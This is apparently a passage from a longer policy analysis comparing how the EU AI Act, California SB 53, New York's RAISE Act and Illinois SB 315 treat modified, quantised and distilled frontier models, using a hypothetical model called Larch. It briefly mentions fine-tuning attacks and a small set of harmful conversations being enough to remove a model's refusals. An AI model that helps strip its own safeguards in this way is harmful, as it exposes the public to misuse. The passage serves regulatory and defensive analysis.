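The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification produces "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". As a guide, it considers whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that this test never applies to the original provider.

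A third of Larch's compute is 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to train its 70 billion weights on another 10 trillion tokens. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would have been stricter for companies that modify large models than for those that modify small ones.

A modifier often won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't estimate the figure, the substitute threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other general-purpose model. For Larch, that is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to train on about 8 trillion tokens.

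A company that passes the test has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce that risk.

The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and according to the guidelines, few current modifications reach the threshold.

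Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Fine-tuning Larch on 100 million tokens of harmful conversations would use a hundred-thousandth of the threshold compute, and could remove most of its refusals. Ten harmful conversations were enough to do this in the quantisation experiments by Chen and colleagues. The Commission could still call such fine-tuning a significant change in systemic risk, because the one-third test is only a guide. But the Commission's FAQ presents one third as the deciding figure, so a company that read only the FAQ would conclude that it had no duties.

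The guidelines also don't cover a series of modifications. If one company adds training worth 20 per cent of Larch's compute, and a second company adds the same amount to the result, neither passes the threshold, although the final model has had 40 per cent more training than Larch.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The code reduces the work for a model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market. The company compares one version of its model with one version of a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk. Larch Mini, for example, could qualify for the reduced work on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

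The reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, the company found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has the report.
2. The company knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code assumes this for the company's own models. For anyone else's, the company needs everything it would take to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.
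3. There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, quick benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
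3. The company knows of no difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, and has no other good reason to think the risk is higher.

The company must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. If the model qualifies, several duties no longer apply:

| Duty under the code | For a "similarly safe or safer" model |
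|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model | Not required |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Update the report on a top model every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified |
| Publish a summary of the report | Not required |
| Carry out a full risk assessment before release | Required, but the company can reuse results that are still appropriate |
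| Send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison | Required |
| Report serious incidents | Required |

A company can also go without outside evaluation if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. It then has to treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty.

The benchmark condition works well for dangerous knowledge. If Larch Mini scores far below Larch on every biology test, experts probably don't need to spend weeks confirming that it is weaker. For refusals, the developer depends more on the third condition, which covers only differences the developer knows about or has good reason to suspect. A developer that never ran jailbreak tests on Larch Mini would not know of any weakness. But the experiments on distillation and quantisation give it good reason to suspect one, so it should run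 those tests before claiming the exemption.

The first condition for reference models is also easier for older models to meet. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so the model could serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, if Anthropic had no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The danger is limited because a new model that scores no higher than Opus 4 would be weak by current standards.

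If a reference model turns out to be less safe than the company thought, the company has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. During that time, people can keep using the models that relied on the comparison. A company could easily find that it had overestimated a reference model's safety, as happened in August 2026 when Anthropic became less confident in its models' alignment.

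The code is less clear about whether a model released under the exemption can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk could add up over several releases, as they can under a company's own policy. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and one released without outside evaluation arguably hasn't. The safer reading is that such a model can't serve as a reference, but the code does not state this outright.

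### Three changed versions of Larch

Suppose Larch's developer releases a 4-bit copy. The same provider made it from the same pretraining run, so it is the same model, and the one-third test does not apply. If the copy's abilities and behaviour are materially unchanged, the developer can rely on its earlier assessment. If the copy refuses far fewer requests for help with weapons, the developer has made a material change on purpose and must complete a new full assessment before releasing it. The developer can find out which is true only by running a safety test, as Kadadekar's results showed. The copy could also qualify as "similarly safe or safer", since compression rarely raises benchmark scores by much, but only if its safeguards still work.

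Larch Mini is harder to classify. Suppose it has 8 billion weights, and the developer trained it from scratch on 5 trillion tokens that Larch wrote. The Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that led it to define a model broadly, which suggests that Larch Mini belongs to Larch's lifecycle. But Larch Mini also had its own large training run, which could mark the start of a new model.

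If it is a new model, the rules that apply depend on its compute. Its own training took 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Under the guidelines, the developer excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute the teacher used to write private training data. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, so Larch's 5 trillion tokens add 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The total, 9.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, is less than a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

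The systemic-risk rules would then not apply to Larch Mini, unless its abilities matched those of the most advanced models or the Commission designated it anyway. If it is a version of Larch, the rules apply, and the developer would probably try to show that it is similarly safe. The guidelines do not settle which reading is right.

In the third case, another company downloads Larch and trains it on 12 trillion tokens of scientific text. This takes about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 40 per cent of the original compute, so the company becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk. It would struggle to use Larch as a safe reference model, because it may lack information beyond the weights that it needs to assess Larch, and because the extra training would probably raise the new model's scores on some of the biology benchmarks.

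If the company had used only 2 trillion tokens, it would not normally be a provider, and nobody would have to assess the modified version as a separate model. The original developer has to consider such versions in advance, because the code requires its safeguards to be robust enough for the way it releases the model, including against fine-tuning attacks. A developer can check this before release by fine-tuning the model as an attacker might, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

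If the company fine-tuned Larch through the developer's API, the Commission would have to decide whether the company or the developer had modified it. Control over the weights may be an important factor, and the developer would still have them.

### California's "substantially modified" models

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Larch is below this threshold, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the total includes the first training run, later fine-tuning and other modifications. A model that took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to pretrain is below the threshold, but another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> of reinforcement learning would bring it to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and make it a frontier model.

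The law applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. Its definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore probably does not become a frontier developer.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report is due before or at the time of release (Mayer Brown, 2025). It covers basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses (ZwillGen). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

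SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, but the law does not itself specify which tests to repeat. It therefore makes companies' own policies legally binding. If a company's framework calls for new biology tests after every major update, skipping them could break the law, while a company with a vaguer framework has more freedom.

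SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and so needs a report. The public can then see the company's rule and check whether the company follows it. But the law gives no figure for what counts as substantial, so two companies can make the same change to similar models and disagree about whether it requires a report.

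### New York's deleted clause and Illinois's audits

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have covered any model trained from a frontier model through "knowledge distillation" if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). A small model could have counted as a frontier model without using 10<sup>26</sup> operations itself.

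The governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the distillation clause. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* also reports.

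New York's law therefore covers a distilled model only if that model exceeds the compute threshold on its own, which a small model rarely will. The company that made it may still have duties because of its larger models.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits cover the developer and are due once a year regardless of when it releases models, so a model update made a month after one audit could be in use for eleven months before the next.

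| Law | Which changed versions it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Every version that a provider develops from one pretraining run; another company's version if the change is significant | Continuous risk assessment, with a new full assessment before a material change under the code |
| California, SB 53 | New and "substantially modified" frontier models | A public report by the time of release |
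| New York, RAISE Act | Models above the compute threshold, with no separate rule for distilled ones | Published safety protocols |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No particular version, because the audit is of the developer | An independent audit every year from 2028 |

### What counts as a large change

Lawyers have noticed that much depends on undefined words. In the EU, whether a change is "significant" depends on the individual case, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) advises companies to consider carefully whether their work on a model has produced a new one. The code also sets no numerical thresholds for a "material" change or a "negligible" margin of error. Compute is uncertain too, because the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 per cent. If a modifier estimates that it used 30 per cent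 of the original compute, the true figure could be above or below one third.

Some of the updates described earlier show how hard these words are to apply. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the share of messages that broke policy in the self-harm test tripled. This large change in behaviour may not matter under laws that are mainly about catastrophes. SB 53 focuses on events such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the risks that the EU code requires every company to assess are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

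Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch without touching the weights. Under the EU code, two versions of a model can differ in their safeguards alone, so such a change could require a new assessment if it materially raised the risk. SB 53 refers to a modified version of a "model", and it is less clear whether new classifiers around the same weights would count as one.

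A developer could make its own rule more precise by using the margins described for near-final checkpoints. For example, it could call an update substantial unless tests rule out a rise of more than one percentage point in harmful answers. SB 53 does not require a number, but outsiders could check such a rule much more easily than a promise to report important changes.

### Distillation without permission

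A company can also distil someone else's model by collecting its answers through an app or API. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

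The original developer's tests do not cover a new model trained on its model's answers. The developer doesn't have the new model's weights, can't add classifiers to it and often won't know that it exists. If the company that trained the new model offers it in the EU, that company is the provider and has its own duties. It does not have to count the compute used to train the original model, known as the teacher. It should count the compute the teacher used to write the answers, but it could only guess at that figure. New York's deleted clause might have covered some of these models, but only if their makers were large enough for the law to apply.

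### Too little testing or too much

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is a "pretty broad ranging clause", according to the speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the speaker's example, a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small models of one family, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has to do very little work specific to those two.

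The main objection to the exemption is that it excludes the people best placed to check whether it should apply. Once the company decides that its new model is no more dangerous than the old one, outsiders don't have to evaluate the model and the public doesn't get a summary of the report. The AI Office still receives the company's reasons, but it would have to run its own tests to find a weakness the company had missed. The lawmakers who passed New York's original bill also wanted wider coverage, at least for distilled models.

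Others think the duties are too heavy. While the code was still a draft, industry critics argued that reports every six months would take safety researchers away from their work to write redundant documents. They wanted companies to report only after major shifts in a model's risk. They also objected to giving outside evaluators so much time, computing power and access. The final code partly addresses the complaint about reporting by letting a company skip the six-month update if nothing relevant has changed.

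The Commission has made a similar argument in favour of smaller companies. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened" with all the obligations.

The experts who led the drafting of the code wrote it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. But in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the code, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced models, and to review the code regularly, for example every two years.

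The code's 20 business days for most evaluations are nearly a whole working month, so a developer that made a material change every month and repeated every evaluation would be testing almost constantly. In practice it would have to reuse old results, which the code allows, and its compliance would depend on how well it could show that those results still applied.

Critics of repeated reports have a good case when a model hasn't changed, and the code already makes an exception for that. The argument for skipping outside evaluation is weaker. A short external test of refusals and jailbreak resistance would cost far less than a full evaluation and would check the part of the company's comparison that capability benchmarks are most likely to miss.
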